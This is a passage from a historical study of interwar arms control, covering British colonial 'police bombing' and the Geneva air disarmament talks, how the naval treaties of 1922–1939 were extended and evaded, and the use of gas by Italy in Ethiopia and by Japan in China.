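Britain had another reason to hesitate. It was already using bombers to control people in territories it ruled, a practice its officials called police bombing. The RAF took charge of security in Iraq in October 1922 and also operated in Aden, Transjordan and the hills on India's north-west frontier. When a tribe rebelled, officials usually warned it and, if it did not submit, sent aircraft to bomb its villages or livestock instead of sending a column of troops.

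The RAF needed this work to remain a separate service. It had been independent only since 1918, and in the 1920s the army and navy both tried to take it over. Scovill found that it survived partly because it could control large areas with fewer British casualties and at much lower cost than the army.

Londonderry used the same argument against a ban on bombing. In February 1932 he told the Cabinet that aircraft had saved many millions of pounds. He quoted Sir Percy Cox and Sir Henry Dobbs, two former high commissioners in Iraq. Dobbs said that a would-be rebel now heard an aeroplane overhead almost before he had made his plans, and that in most cases its appearance was enough to stop him. Cox and Dobbs were not neutral witnesses, because both had governed with the help of these aircraft, and neither was in a position to count the people killed in the villages.

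Others in the British government agreed with Londonderry. The Government of India wanted freedom to bomb anything except open towns. The army, which might have welcomed the end of a rival, said it strongly opposed replacing the RAF's squadrons in Iraq with troops. South Africa asked to keep a squadron to use inside its own borders.

Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister for India, saw that an exception for police work could undermine a wider agreement. If Britain kept bombers for India, France would insist on keeping some for North Africa, which it could quickly fly back to Europe. An exception to a rule about using bombers would therefore have affected possession too, since each colonial power would have kept trained squadrons within reach of its neighbours' cities.

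On 5 April 1932, British ministers had agreed to support a ban on dropping bombs on "the territory or shipping of another Sovereign State". This would have protected London while still allowing Britain to bomb its own colonies, so Britain would not have needed to ask for an exception. The Geneva Protocol similarly did not cover a state's use of gas in its own colonies.

### From Hoover's plan to Baldwin's speech

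The Geneva conference first tried to limit weapons by type. In April it asked its technical committees which weapons were the most offensive or the most dangerous to civilians. Germany moved that all military aviation was offensive, citing the treaty that had abolished German military aviation. The Air Commission rejected the motion by 22 votes to 7 and decided that any air armament could be used offensively to some extent, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). That conclusion was true, but it gave the conference no basis for banning some kinds of aircraft and keeping others.

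Baldwin, by then deputy to Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald, had become impatient with the experts. In May, at his suggestion, the Cabinet asked Simon to draft a treaty that would abolish military and naval aircraft and put civil aviation under international control. At a meeting with the Dominions on 6 June, Baldwin said the idea was his own and the world faced disaster unless somebody acted. The heads of the army and navy supported it, although both doubted it would save money. Londonderry warned that months of negotiation would leave the RAF under "a kind of suspended death sentence". The ministers reached no decision.

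President Herbert Hoover made his own proposal on 22 June. He wanted to abolish all bombers, prohibit all bombing from the air, cut by a third the part of each army that was not needed to keep order at home, and reduce navies in proportion. Hoover reasoned that governments had renounced aggressive war in the Kellogg Pact of 1928, so they needed arms only for defence. Germany and the Soviet Union supported the plan, while France and Japan opposed it. Simon praised its boldness but still had reservations.

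In the two days before Hoover's announcement, the British, French and American delegations had privately agreed to a narrower ban. It would prohibit bombing except near actual military operations, and would not cover measures against "raids or disturbances" in colonies. The American delegates had accepted an exception for police bombing that their government would denounce a year later.

On 23 July the conference ended its first session with a resolution that absolutely prohibited air attacks on civilians. The parties would also abolish all bombing among themselves, subject to agreement on measures to make the rule effective. These measures included limits on the number and characteristics of military aircraft, public information about civil aircraft, and an international regime for larger civil aircraft. Germany rejected the resolution because it did not address equality, and stayed away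 when the conference resumed in the autumn.

The resolution's conditions contained almost all the difficult questions. In *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, De Madariaga (1932) reviewed what remained to be done as of October. The ban on attacking civilians was easy to write, but he thought it would be purely theoretical unless governments also abolished bombing or restricted it to military targets. Governments had not agreed which aircraft were offensive. A sub-committee had drafted rules on airlines' aircraft, staff and subsidies, but had yet to deal with supervision or the international regime.

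On 10 November the opposition moved a motion in the House of Commons accusing the government of obstructing disarmament. Baldwin's reply became famous for the line "The bomber will always get through." He said that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing, and that the only defence was offence, which meant killing more women and children more quickly than the enemy did. He predicted that if governments limited the size of bombs, scientists would immediately try to make a powerful bomb the size of a walnut. He did not think a ban on bombing was feasible unless governments also controlled civil aviation.

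Baldwin argued that partial limits would fail and that only a plan that included airliners had any chance. The draft he had asked for in May followed the same reasoning, but he proposed no such plan in the speech. People later quoted the speech as proof that both disarmament and rearmament were useless, a claim broader than his argument.

### The British draft of March 1933

Germany agreed to return to the disarmament conference in December 1932, after Britain, France, Italy and the United States recognised its right to equality within a system of security for all. France and Germany understood this phrase differently. Adolf Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933.

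Anthony Eden, a junior minister at Geneva, and several officials then wrote a complete treaty to rescue the conference. MacDonald presented it in March. In the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), the articles on aircraft combine a use ban with possession limits:

- Article 34 abolishes bombing from the air "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions".
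- Article 35 tells a permanent commission to plan the complete abolition of military and naval aircraft, which depends on effective supervision of civil aviation. If supervision proves impossible, the commission must work out the smallest number of aircraft each country needs.
- Articles 36 and 40 set ceilings in the meantime. Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States may each have 500 aircraft in service, and smaller countries between 25 and 200.
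- Article 37 limits the empty weight of a military aircraft to three tons, except for troop carriers and flying boats.

Governments had to remove half of their surplus aircraft by 30 June 1936 and the rest by the time the treaty expired. Airliners mattered here too, because a large one could be heavier than any bomber the weight limit allowed.

The draft gave Germany equality on land but not in the air. Germany and France could each keep 200,000 soldiers in Europe, though France could keep another 200,000 overseas. The table of aircraft left Germany out, so Germany had to stay at its January 1933 level, officially zero. A German government could therefore welcome the articles on soldiers and still object to those on aircraft.

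The police exception originated in a December warning from Sir Francis Humphrys, the British ambassador in Baghdad, that abolishing bombing would paralyse the RAF in Iraq. Iraq had become independent that October but still relied on British aircraft. When Simon passed the warning to the Cabinet, he suggested abolishing bombers except those needed for police work "in outlying places". This wording, with small changes, became the end of Article 34.

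Delegates strongly criticised the exception when the conference discussed it on 27 May. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Aerial Bombing* (1933), they asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy a fruit of civilisation that Europeans were giving up. The Chinese delegate, Wellington Koo, described what his country had suffered from foreign air raids. Hugh Wilson of the United States said the ban had to be "absolute, unqualified and universal", because any exception would weaken the growing belief that bombing was a crime.

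Eden replied that aircraft saved lives because the alternative was to send troops, and that a warning was usually enough. He also offered to name the regions the exception would cover. *Aerial Armament*, a newspaper editorial published that month, defended him, arguing that the frontier tribes knew no law but force. Despite the criticism, Article 34 passed its first reading with the exception in it.

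Wilson was right about the moral force of a complete ban. Britain could hardly call bombing a crime in Europe while calling it humane in Iraq. Even if Eden's argument was correct, it concerned the casualties involved in controlling these regions, not whether the people living there deserved the protection Londoners wanted for themselves.

The draft made the abolition of air forces depend on supervising airliners, but work on civil aviation had stopped. A minister later told parliament that the Air Commission held its last meeting on 17 March 1933, the day after the date on the draft (Hansard, 1936).

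### Germany leaves

On 14 October 1933 Simon presented a revised plan under which the heavily armed powers would make their main reductions only after a trial period of several years. Germany left the conference that day and announced that it would leave the League.

The British government kept trying, and on 3 November Simon sent the Cabinet a new plan to ban all bombing between European powers, and between any other parties that accepted the same obligation. He and Londonderry both proposed dropping the police exception, which was hardly needed because a ban that applied only between the parties did not cover colonies. If the powers had not abolished military aircraft after two years, Germany could acquire 100 a year, up to 500. The ministers decided that it was no use negotiating details until the main powers, including Germany, had talked to one another.

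Germany was already building an air force. At the end of November, British intelligence estimated that Germany had 234 military aircraft and 65 more under construction, with enough on order to reach 400 by the end of 1934. In December Hitler asked for a legal air force a quarter the size of the combined air forces of France, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

The conference's General Commission met for the last time in June 1934. The next month a member of parliament asked Baldwin to promise that the RAF would not expand unless the conference broke down, and Baldwin refused (Hansard's *Air Armaments*). On 30 July the House of Commons approved a plan to add forty-one and a half squadrons to the RAF over five years at a cost of £20 million.

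### How close was a ban?

Philip Noel-Baker, who worked for the conference's president, Arthur Henderson, believed Britain had thrown away a real chance. He wrote in 1958 that Baldwin and Simon had wanted to accept Hoover's plan and abolish national air forces, but that Londonderry had defeated them. The Labour Party had blamed Londonderry and police bombing since the early 1930s.

Some of the Cabinet papers support Noel-Baker. Baldwin originated a plan for abolition, Simon drafted it, and the ministers for the army and navy backed it. The July resolution committed most of the conference in principle to ending bombing. Henderson still found some agreement on abolishing bombing when he toured European capitals in the summer of 1933.

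Scovill read the same papers and concluded that Londonderry had only said in public what many others in the government thought. India, the Colonial Office, the Dominions Office and the Admiralty all supported him on police bombing. Scovill also found Baldwin and Simon less committed than Noel-Baker claimed. Simon described the abolition plan as a test of opinion, and Baldwin would not argue for it in front of the Dominions because the Cabinet was undecided. The historian John Wheeler-Bennett, who wrote about the conference soon afterwards, thought it was already failing in July 1932.

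Of the proposals, the abolition of air forces has the strongest evidence against its feasibility. It required a system for controlling airliners that nobody had finished designing and several governments had already rejected. It also required France to give up its lead over Germany, even though Britain refused to give France a guarantee. Londonderry did not create either problem. The police exception lost Britain goodwill in the spring of 1933. Simon and Londonderry were both ready to drop it by November, but Germany had already left the conference.

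A simple ban on bombing between states was more realistic. British ministers had agreed to propose one in April 1932, and the British, French and American delegations had settled on a looser version in June. Like the Geneva Protocol, it would have needed no inspectors or rules for airlines. Londonderry expected an enemy to break it in war, as Germany had broken the ban on gas, and MacDonald answered that it might at least spare London in the first hours. But the conference made the ban depend on limits to air forces and control of airliners, because most governments did not trust a promise from a neighbour that still had bombers. A ban alone would also have left France with its bombers and Germany with no legal air force, so it would have met neither France's demand for security nor Germany's demand for equality.

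## How the naval limits were extended, evaded and abandoned, 1922–1939

While governments tried and failed to agree on limits for bombers, the strongest navies kept to the limits on capital ships they had accepted at Washington. The same treaty capped other warships at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't restrict their number. Naval competition shifted to these ships, and the powers spent much of the next fourteen years trying to restrict them.

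### The ceiling becomes the standard

After the First World War a cruiser normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons and carried 6-inch guns. It scouted for the battle fleet, escorted convoys and hunted enemy merchant ships. Britain's *Hawkins* class, designed for long searches for German raiders, was unusually big at 9,750 tons, with 7.5-inch guns. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) found that American officers stationed in London during the war had admired these ships, and that by 1920 American planners wanted ten cruisers of 10,000 tons. Hughes's limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns followed the advice of the General Board, the navy's senior advisers on ship design, so it was close to what American admirals already hoped to build.

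The battleship holiday made cruisers the largest warships, apart from carriers, that a navy could freely add. A navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns now risked meeting one of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds, compared with 100 for a 6-inch shell, which crews could load by hand. The 6-inch gun therefore fired faster and scored more hits. The General Board still chose the 8-inch gun, and Fanning suspects it did so simply because the gun was larger.

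Designers then had to fit everything into 10,000 tons. The Americans also wanted a range of 10,000 miles and a speed of 35 knots, which left little weight for armour. In Britain, the admiral in charge of warship construction thought in February 1926 that the new *Kent* and *London* classes had too many guns and too little protection, especially around the magazines. Their 8-inch guns also lost shell velocity after a few rounds. One senior gunnery officer suggested, without much conviction, giving up the 8-inch gun altogether.

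In 1923 Japan began building four of these cruisers, and the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The American General Board asked for sixteen. Politicians then cut the requests. Britain's first Labour government reduced a batch of eight to five, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, Congress authorised eight but at first paid for only two. The United States eventually built eighteen cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain and Australia fifteen, Japan twelve, and France and Italy seven each.

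Japan moved fastest to build cruisers. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, calculated that by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States. That was nearly 140 per cent of the American total, although Japan's battleship limit was 60 per cent of the American one. The historian Sadao Asada, quoted by Costlow, wrote that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers to be "substitutes" for battleships. Pen & Sword's description of its book *Warships After London* says that France also used cruisers and submarines to make up for its inferiority in capital ships.

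The building of heavy cruisers is a clear case of substitution, in which competition shifts from a limited weapon to one that is not limited. The scale was modest. By official figures, the heavy cruisers of the three largest navies totalled about 435,000 tons, roughly a quarter of the capital-ship tonnage those navies had scrapped or cancelled under the Washington treaty. The Americans had wanted such ships before the treaty, so it did not create all of the demand.

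### The Geneva conference of 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the naval powers to Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) explains that France and Italy declined, and that the United States, Britain and Japan arrived with incompatible plans. The Americans wanted to apply the battleship ratio to cruisers, with about 250,000 tons each for themselves and Britain. Because they had few bases in the Pacific, they needed large cruisers that could carry a lot of fuel, and 250,000 tons would allow twenty-five ships of 10,000 tons each.

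The British still wanted seventy cruisers to protect their trade routes, and could afford them only if most were small. They proposed dividing cruisers into a heavy class and a light class of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Even seventy light cruisers would have come to 525,000 tons, more than twice the American figure. The United States would then have had to pay for a much larger fleet than it wanted or accept having fewer cruisers than Britain. Japan cared less about the type of ship than about raising its ratio to 70 per cent.

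Bad diplomacy made an agreement less likely. Before the talks, the American admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth" if they would not accept 60 per cent. The senior American diplomat later lost his temper with the British in public. Neither Coolidge nor Baldwin, the British prime minister, had staked much on the conference, and neither intervened to save it. Winston Churchill, then finance minister, dismissed the quarrel as one over "silly little cruisers". But better diplomacy would not have settled how to fit a single tonnage limit to two navies when one needed long-range ships and the other needed many ships.

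### The London treaty of 1930

By January 1930, when the five powers met in London, the stock-market crash had given governments a strong reason to save money. Britain, the United States and Japan also had new leaders who wanted the talks to succeed. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, led his country's delegation. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, had closed his country's code-breaking office the year before, so this time the British, rather than the Americans, read the other delegations' telegrams.

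The treaty took up Britain's idea of two classes of cruiser, separated by gun size. The full text, NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, sets these totals for the end of 1936:

| Tons | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
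| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

It also capped the number of heavy cruisers at eighteen for the United States, fifteen for the British Empire and twelve for Japan. The British gave up their demand for seventy cruisers, and the Americans accepted that Britain would have more light cruisers.

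Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Tsuneo Matsudaira worked out the compromise on Japan's share. Japan got almost 70 per cent overall but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, the ships its admirals cared about most. In return, the United States agreed to finish its last three heavy cruisers no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938. In 1935 Japan would therefore have 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers to America's 150,000, or 72 per cent. When the treaty expired at the end of 1936, the United States could have only sixteen heavy cruisers, and Japan would still have about 68 per cent of the American tonnage. The 60 per cent ratio, which Japanese officers found intolerable, would not take full effect until 1938, after the treaty had ended.

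The five powers also extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936, and the three largest navies gave up nine more old capital ships between them. This left Britain and the United States with fifteen each and Japan with nine, levels they would otherwise have reached only gradually. Small aircraft carriers, which the Washington limits had not covered, now counted towards each navy's total. The treaty still relied on governments' own declarations for verification.

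France and Italy refused to join the part of the treaty that set these totals. Britain worried that they might build large numbers of ships, so Article 21 contained an escalator clause, which let a party exceed its limits if an outside state's building threatened it. That party could announce how much extra tonnage it needed and why, and the other two could then make proportionate increases. Britain could therefore sign without relying on French restraint for its security, although a French building programme could have raised American and Japanese limits as well.

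The treaty created an exemption for surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan used it to build torpedo boats with the armament of much larger vessels. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in March 1934.

### Submarines and merchant ships

The 1922 Washington treaty that France never ratified would have banned all submarine attacks on merchant ships and let countries try offenders as if they were pirates. In 1930 the negotiators dropped both ideas and kept the older requirement that submarines follow the same rules as surface warships. Under Article 22 of the 1930 treaty, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in "a place of safety". Lifeboats counted only if the weather was mild enough and land or another ship was close. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively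 resisted a search.

This article had no expiry date, but some signatories had not ratified the treaty. On 6 November 1936 the five naval powers restated the rules in a separate protocol and invited every other state to join. Germany joined that month, and nearly fifty states had accepted the rules by 1939.

Governments found it much easier to accept the rules for submarine attacks on merchant ships than to design a submarine that could follow them. A submarine had no room for another ship's crew, and to stop a vessel it had to surface, where a single gun might sink it. The naval treaties also allowed governments to strengthen merchant ships' decks in peacetime so that they could carry guns. The rules did not settle whether a merchant ship lost its protection if it carried a gun, sailed in a convoy or reported the submarine's position by radio, so both sides would have to decide this during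 the next war.

### False tonnages

Designers who could not fit a good cruiser into 10,000 tons could also exceed the limit and report a false figure. Hoffman found that Japan understated the displacement of its new cruisers by up to 3,000 tons.

The 1930 limits affected both the design of Japan's *Mogami* class and the tonnage Japan declared for it. Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it designed four light ones with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, the largest calibre allowed in the light class. It declared them at 8,500 tons, but they displaced more than 11,000. Some of the extra weight came from strengthening the hulls after the *Tomozuru* disaster and a typhoon that damaged the fleet in 1935. Japan had planned the turrets so that it could later replace them with 8-inch ones, and it did so in 1939 and 1940, when no treaty bound it. The United States answered with its own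 fifteen-gun light cruisers, the *Brooklyn* class.

Hoffman argues that false figures gave Japan bigger ships but not more of them, which is true of heavy cruisers because the treaty limited their number. The treaty limited light cruisers only by total tonnage, so understating their size could also leave room for extra ships. Japan understated the four *Mogami*-class light cruisers by about 10,000 tons in total, a tenth of its light cruiser allowance.

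Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by well over 1,000 tons. The British could tell that one of them, *Gorizia*, was overweight when it came to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion in 1936. They detected the violation only because of this accident, as the treaties gave nobody the right to dock and measure a foreign ship. The United States had also stretched the rules with its two large carriers, and Britain protested about how the Americans modernised their battleships.

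The cheating probably had little effect on the war. Hoffman attributes Japan's early victories in surface battles around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, none of which depended on a cruiser's size. Naval Gazing argues more convincingly for the limits. A "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons had an unfair advantage, but opponents would still rather face it than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. A government that wanted to hide its cheating could exceed the limits only so far, because its ships had to look roughly legal.

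### The Japanese navy turns against the treaties

The London treaty split the Japanese navy. Katō Tomosaburō had accepted the Washington ratio because he reasoned that a weaker country gained by holding richer rivals to a fixed proportion. He died in 1923. By 1930 his former adviser Katō Kanji was chief of the naval staff and insisted on 70 per cent in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi replied that if the conference failed, Japan would face a race it could not win.

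Hamaguchi went to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make every effort to conclude a treaty. The cabinet then approved the compromise, and members of the Japanese delegation in London came to blows over it. Hamaguchi still had to fight for ratification, which he won. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died the following year. Katō Kanji had failed to stop the treaty, but over the next few years his supporters forced its defenders out of the navy's senior posts.

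In September 1931 the Japanese army began to occupy Manchuria, and in 1933 Japan announced it was leaving the League of Nations. The Japanese navy now demanded a "common upper limit", the right to a fleet as large as Britain's or America's. Britain and the United States both had to divide their ships between oceans, so equal totals would have made Japan much stronger than either in the western Pacific.

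Maurer and Maurer argue that the admirals had also come to doubt that American politicians would pay for a large navy. They knew the United States could still outbuild Japan, but the Depression had turned Americans inward. The economic case for limits had weakened too. In the 1920s governments thought cutting arms spending would help their economies, but by the mid-1930s Japan was finding that deficit spending, including on warships, produced growth.

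On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. The one-sentence notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), ended the treaty after 31 December 1936. In an accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they had refused. Saito added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". According to Hoffman, the Japanese navy had begun designing the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships ever built, that year.

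Hull expressed "genuine regret" but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934).

### The agreements of 1935 and 1936

In June 1935, without consulting France, Britain made a separate agreement with Germany that allowed it a navy of up to 35 per cent of the British Empire's tonnage. Germany promised to follow the treaty limits on the size of individual ships. It could have submarines up to 45 per cent of the British total, and in some circumstances as many as Britain. Britain's Washington ceiling for capital ships was 525,000 tons, so Germany was allowed about 184,000 tons, enough for five ships of the largest permitted size.

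The British Admiralty's strategy explains the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement more convincingly than guilt about the harshness of Versailles, the motive Naval Gazing suggests. Maiolo (2014), in *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, rejects the idea that British sea power was declining and points to the Admiralty's efforts to hamper the rise of other navies. Germany was already building submarines and a battleship, *Gneisenau*, in breach of Versailles. Britain could try to enforce the old limits, which it had shown little willingness to do, or get Germany to promise to keep its fleet much smaller than Britain's. But the agreement also helped to end the naval clauses of Versailles without consulting the country that depended on them most. Germany soon broke the new limits as well, declaring the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it displaced nearly 42,000. Hitler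 renounced the agreement in April 1939.

The last general naval conference opened in London in December 1935. Japan repeated its demand for parity, the British and Americans refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. Italy had begun two new battleships in 1934 and France one in 1935, so the holiday in battleship building could not have lasted much longer.

Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty without Japan on 25 March. The text, NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, drops all limits on the number of ships and their total tonnage and keeps only limits on individual ships. Capital ships could still displace up to 35,000 tons, but their guns could not exceed 14 inches. Carriers could displace up to 23,000 tons, down from 27,000. The parties would build no more heavy cruisers before 1943 and no light cruisers above 8,000 tons. They also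 agreed not to build capital ships under 17,500 tons, so that no one could build a slightly larger cruiser and call it a battleship.

The parties promised to tell one another their building plans every year. At least four months before starting a ship, a government had to report the ship's dimensions, speed, guns and torpedo tubes to the others, who would then have time to object or plan a response before construction began. Earlier treaties had required most of this information only when work started.

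The limits could loosen in two ways. If any Washington power had not accepted the 14-inch gun by April 1937, the maximum would return to 16 inches. Under the escalator clause, if a state outside the treaty built or authorised an oversized ship, a party could notify the others, consult them for three months and then exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required.

Britain tried to persuade Japan to accept the 14-inch limit. According to a 1937 U.S. State Department telegram, Britain planned to warn the Japanese that they might be the only ones opposing it and could bring down "the whole Treaty system". Japan still refused, and the limit lapsed. The Americans changed their new battleships to 16-inch guns. Britain had already begun ships designed for 14-inch guns and finished them that way.

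### What foreign governments knew about the *Yamato*

Japan broke no agreement when it laid down *Yamato* in November 1937, because no naval treaty bound it at the time. The ship displaced 62,315 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. Japan hid the work carefully, and even the guns' official name gave their calibre as 40 centimetres (15.7 inches) instead of 46, according to NavWeaps.

Rumours reached foreign governments within months. In February 1938 a member of the British parliament asked about reports of 43,000-ton ships (Hansard, 1938), and Time gave the figure as 46,000. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information and assurances. Japan refused on 12 February, and Anthony Eden, by then foreign secretary, told parliament two days later (Hansard).

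Invoking the escalator clause required an oversized ship, and nobody could prove that Japan had one. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one, but argued that Japan's refusal to give information affected American security enough to justify exceeding the limits. On that basis, the three governments raised the maximum for a battleship to 45,000 tons in June. Japan would not answer their notes, according to the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938). It kept its design secret, but its rivals planned bigger ships anyway.

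Their estimates did not improve. Warshipsresearch's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024) shows from American archives that in November 1941 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported a 40,000-ton battleship with nine 16-inch guns. His report was less accurate than the rumours of 1938, and it also included two pocket battleships that Japan never built. During the war, a captured Japanese clerk told American interrogators that the navy joked about *Yamato*'s "special type" 16-inch guns. American naval intelligence still listed the ship at 40,000 tons and doubted that its guns were larger than 16 inches, according to an account on NavWeaps.

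The treaty system ended with the war in Europe. In August 1939 the British Admiralty considered whether Britain could keep any of the naval treaties if it had to fight Germany, and concluded that too little could be saved to be worth the trouble. Britain denounced them in September.

### Were the treaties worth having?

Samuel Eliot Morison, the US Navy's historian of the Second World War, thought the United States would have been better prepared if it had signed no naval treaties. Costlow develops this criticism, arguing that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might limit or scrap, and that American restraint did not persuade Japan to limit itself. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 argued for an early war because the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. On this view, the treaties spared Japan a naval race it would have lost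 in the 1920s and helped it gain a temporary lead in 1941.

Stimson answered the first part of this criticism in his memoirs, in a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes. He wrote that it was "not the treaty, but Congress and the President, supported by the public" that had stopped the building of warships. The record of the 1920s supports him. Between 1923 and 1932 Congress authorised only one carrier, twenty-two other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties allowed. President Hoover requested no new ships. Even in 1936, American plans did not aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942. Hoffman adds that without any treaty Japan would have had 55 per cent of American capital-ship strength in 1922, so the agreed ratio of 60 per cent conceded little.

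The same evidence weakens one of the arguments made by the treaties' defenders. Historians generally agree that the treaties reduced military spending, but if Congress would have refused to build anyway, not all of the American savings came from the treaties. Katō Tomosaburō had likewise seen no chance of completing Japan's eight-eight fleet. Congress's record on buying ships suggests that the treaties saved less money than their defenders claim and reduced American naval strength less than their critics claim.

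The treaties had a clearer effect on the kinds of ships navies built. No Japanese battleship entered service between *Mutsu* in 1921 and *Yamato* in December 1941. The building holiday also pushed navies towards carriers. The American General Board ranked battleship modernisation first and carriers last, but the navy still got two large carriers because the treaty allowed it to reuse condemned hulls. The limit on Pacific bases led American officers to develop ships with longer range. Japanese officers concentrated on ratios and a single decisive battle, and neglected intelligence and the defence of merchant shipping against submarines.

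The critics have a stronger case about the years after Japan gave notice. John H. Maurer, whom Costlow quotes, calls it "a serious strategic blunder" that Britain and the United States tried to preserve the system in the 1930s instead of treating its end as a signal to rearm. Maurer and Maurer find that President Franklin Roosevelt held back even after the Japanese walked out in 1936, hoping to tempt them into new talks. Although Congress had approved more than a hundred ships in 1934, Roosevelt did not begin the huge programme that Japan could not match until the late 1930s. This criticism concerns how the democracies responded when the limits failed, and it leaves open whether they were right to accept them in 1922.

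Japanese supporters of the limits lost a political struggle at home. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* follows the career of Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the Washington treaty as prime minister. As finance minister in the 1930s, he said he would resist higher naval spending even if Japan left the treaties. Rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936, six weeks after Japan's delegates walked out of the London naval conference.

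*Arms control during the pre-nuclear era* (Kaufman, 1990) examines these treaties from the American side, and *Sunken Treaties* (Goldman, 1994) also studies them at book length. Goldman distinguishes arms control joined to a settlement of political disputes from arms control that deals only with weapons. The Washington conference combined ship limits with agreements on China, Pacific bases and the Anglo-Japanese alliance, while the later conferences dealt almost entirely with ships. Once Japan had occupied Manchuria, the agreement on China no longer worked, and a better cruiser ratio could not replace it.

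## Gas and germ weapons in war, 1935–1945

Italy signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 and broke it in Ethiopia ten years later. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937 and spread plague there from 1940. Yet Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union built up large stocks of gas during the Second World War and did not use them against enemy armies. Scholars still disagree about how much the Protocol contributed to this restraint.

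### Italy in Ethiopia

Italian forces invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. The Protocol bound both countries, because Ethiopia had joined it thirteen days earlier. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, found no reservation by either state.

Italy planned to use gas before it invaded Ethiopia. According to Carnevale's *Proteste inascoltate* (2023), Mussolini personally took responsibility for it, and the armed forces made gas weapons and prepared to store them in Eritrea and Somalia. The Italians began using gas in December 1935, after an Ethiopian counter-offensive had stalled their advance. The main agent was mustard gas, which burns the skin, and many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot. The Ethiopian government listed thirteen places and dates of attack between 22 December 1935 and 7 April 1936. The last use that Grip and Hart record was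 in April 1936.

There is good evidence that Italy used gas, but not of how many people it killed. Red Cross doctors described the wounds, although some who were captured by the Italians said they had to sign denials. American military intelligence later reported that Italy had dropped nearly 4,900 gas bombs. Italy did not officially admit using gas until 1996. A Soviet estimate attributed 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, while Emperor Haile Selassie spoke of tens of thousands of deaths. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish the true figure.

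Italy argued that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid using gas in reply to war crimes, and accused the Ethiopians of atrocities and of firing expanding bullets. This defence was weak, because the Protocol does not cover bullets.

Ethiopia protested to the League of Nations from the end of December 1935. The League's sanctions did not stop the war. Britain and France saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany, and Italian troopships continued to use the Suez Canal. In May 1936 Italy annexed Ethiopia, and in June Haile Selassie told the League's Assembly that aircraft had spread "a fine, death-dealing rain". Elihu Root had promised in 1922 that world opinion could punish a nation that used gas, but Italy kept Ethiopia even though European newspapers reported the attacks widely.

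### Japan in China

War between Japan and China began on 7 July 1937, and the first report of Japan using gas dates from 18 July. China complained to the League that October and again in 1938, but the League did little more than repeat that the civilised world condemned such weapons.

Estimates of the number of Japanese gas attacks in China range from 886 to 2,091 (Grunden 2017, *No Retaliation in Kind*). A 1946 Chinese count, cited in *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, gives 1,312. Most of the attacks involved tear gas and smoke, but Japan was certainly using lethal gas by 1941. An American officer who investigated a three-day battle at Ichang that October confirmed the use of mustard gas and reported 1,600 casualties, including 600 deaths.

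Total casualties are harder to establish. Grunden gives a range of about 37,000 to 80,000. Chinese army records cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII* show at least 2,000 killed and 35,000 injured. These records probably miss many deaths, because if they and the American report were both right, a single battle would account for almost a third of all those killed.

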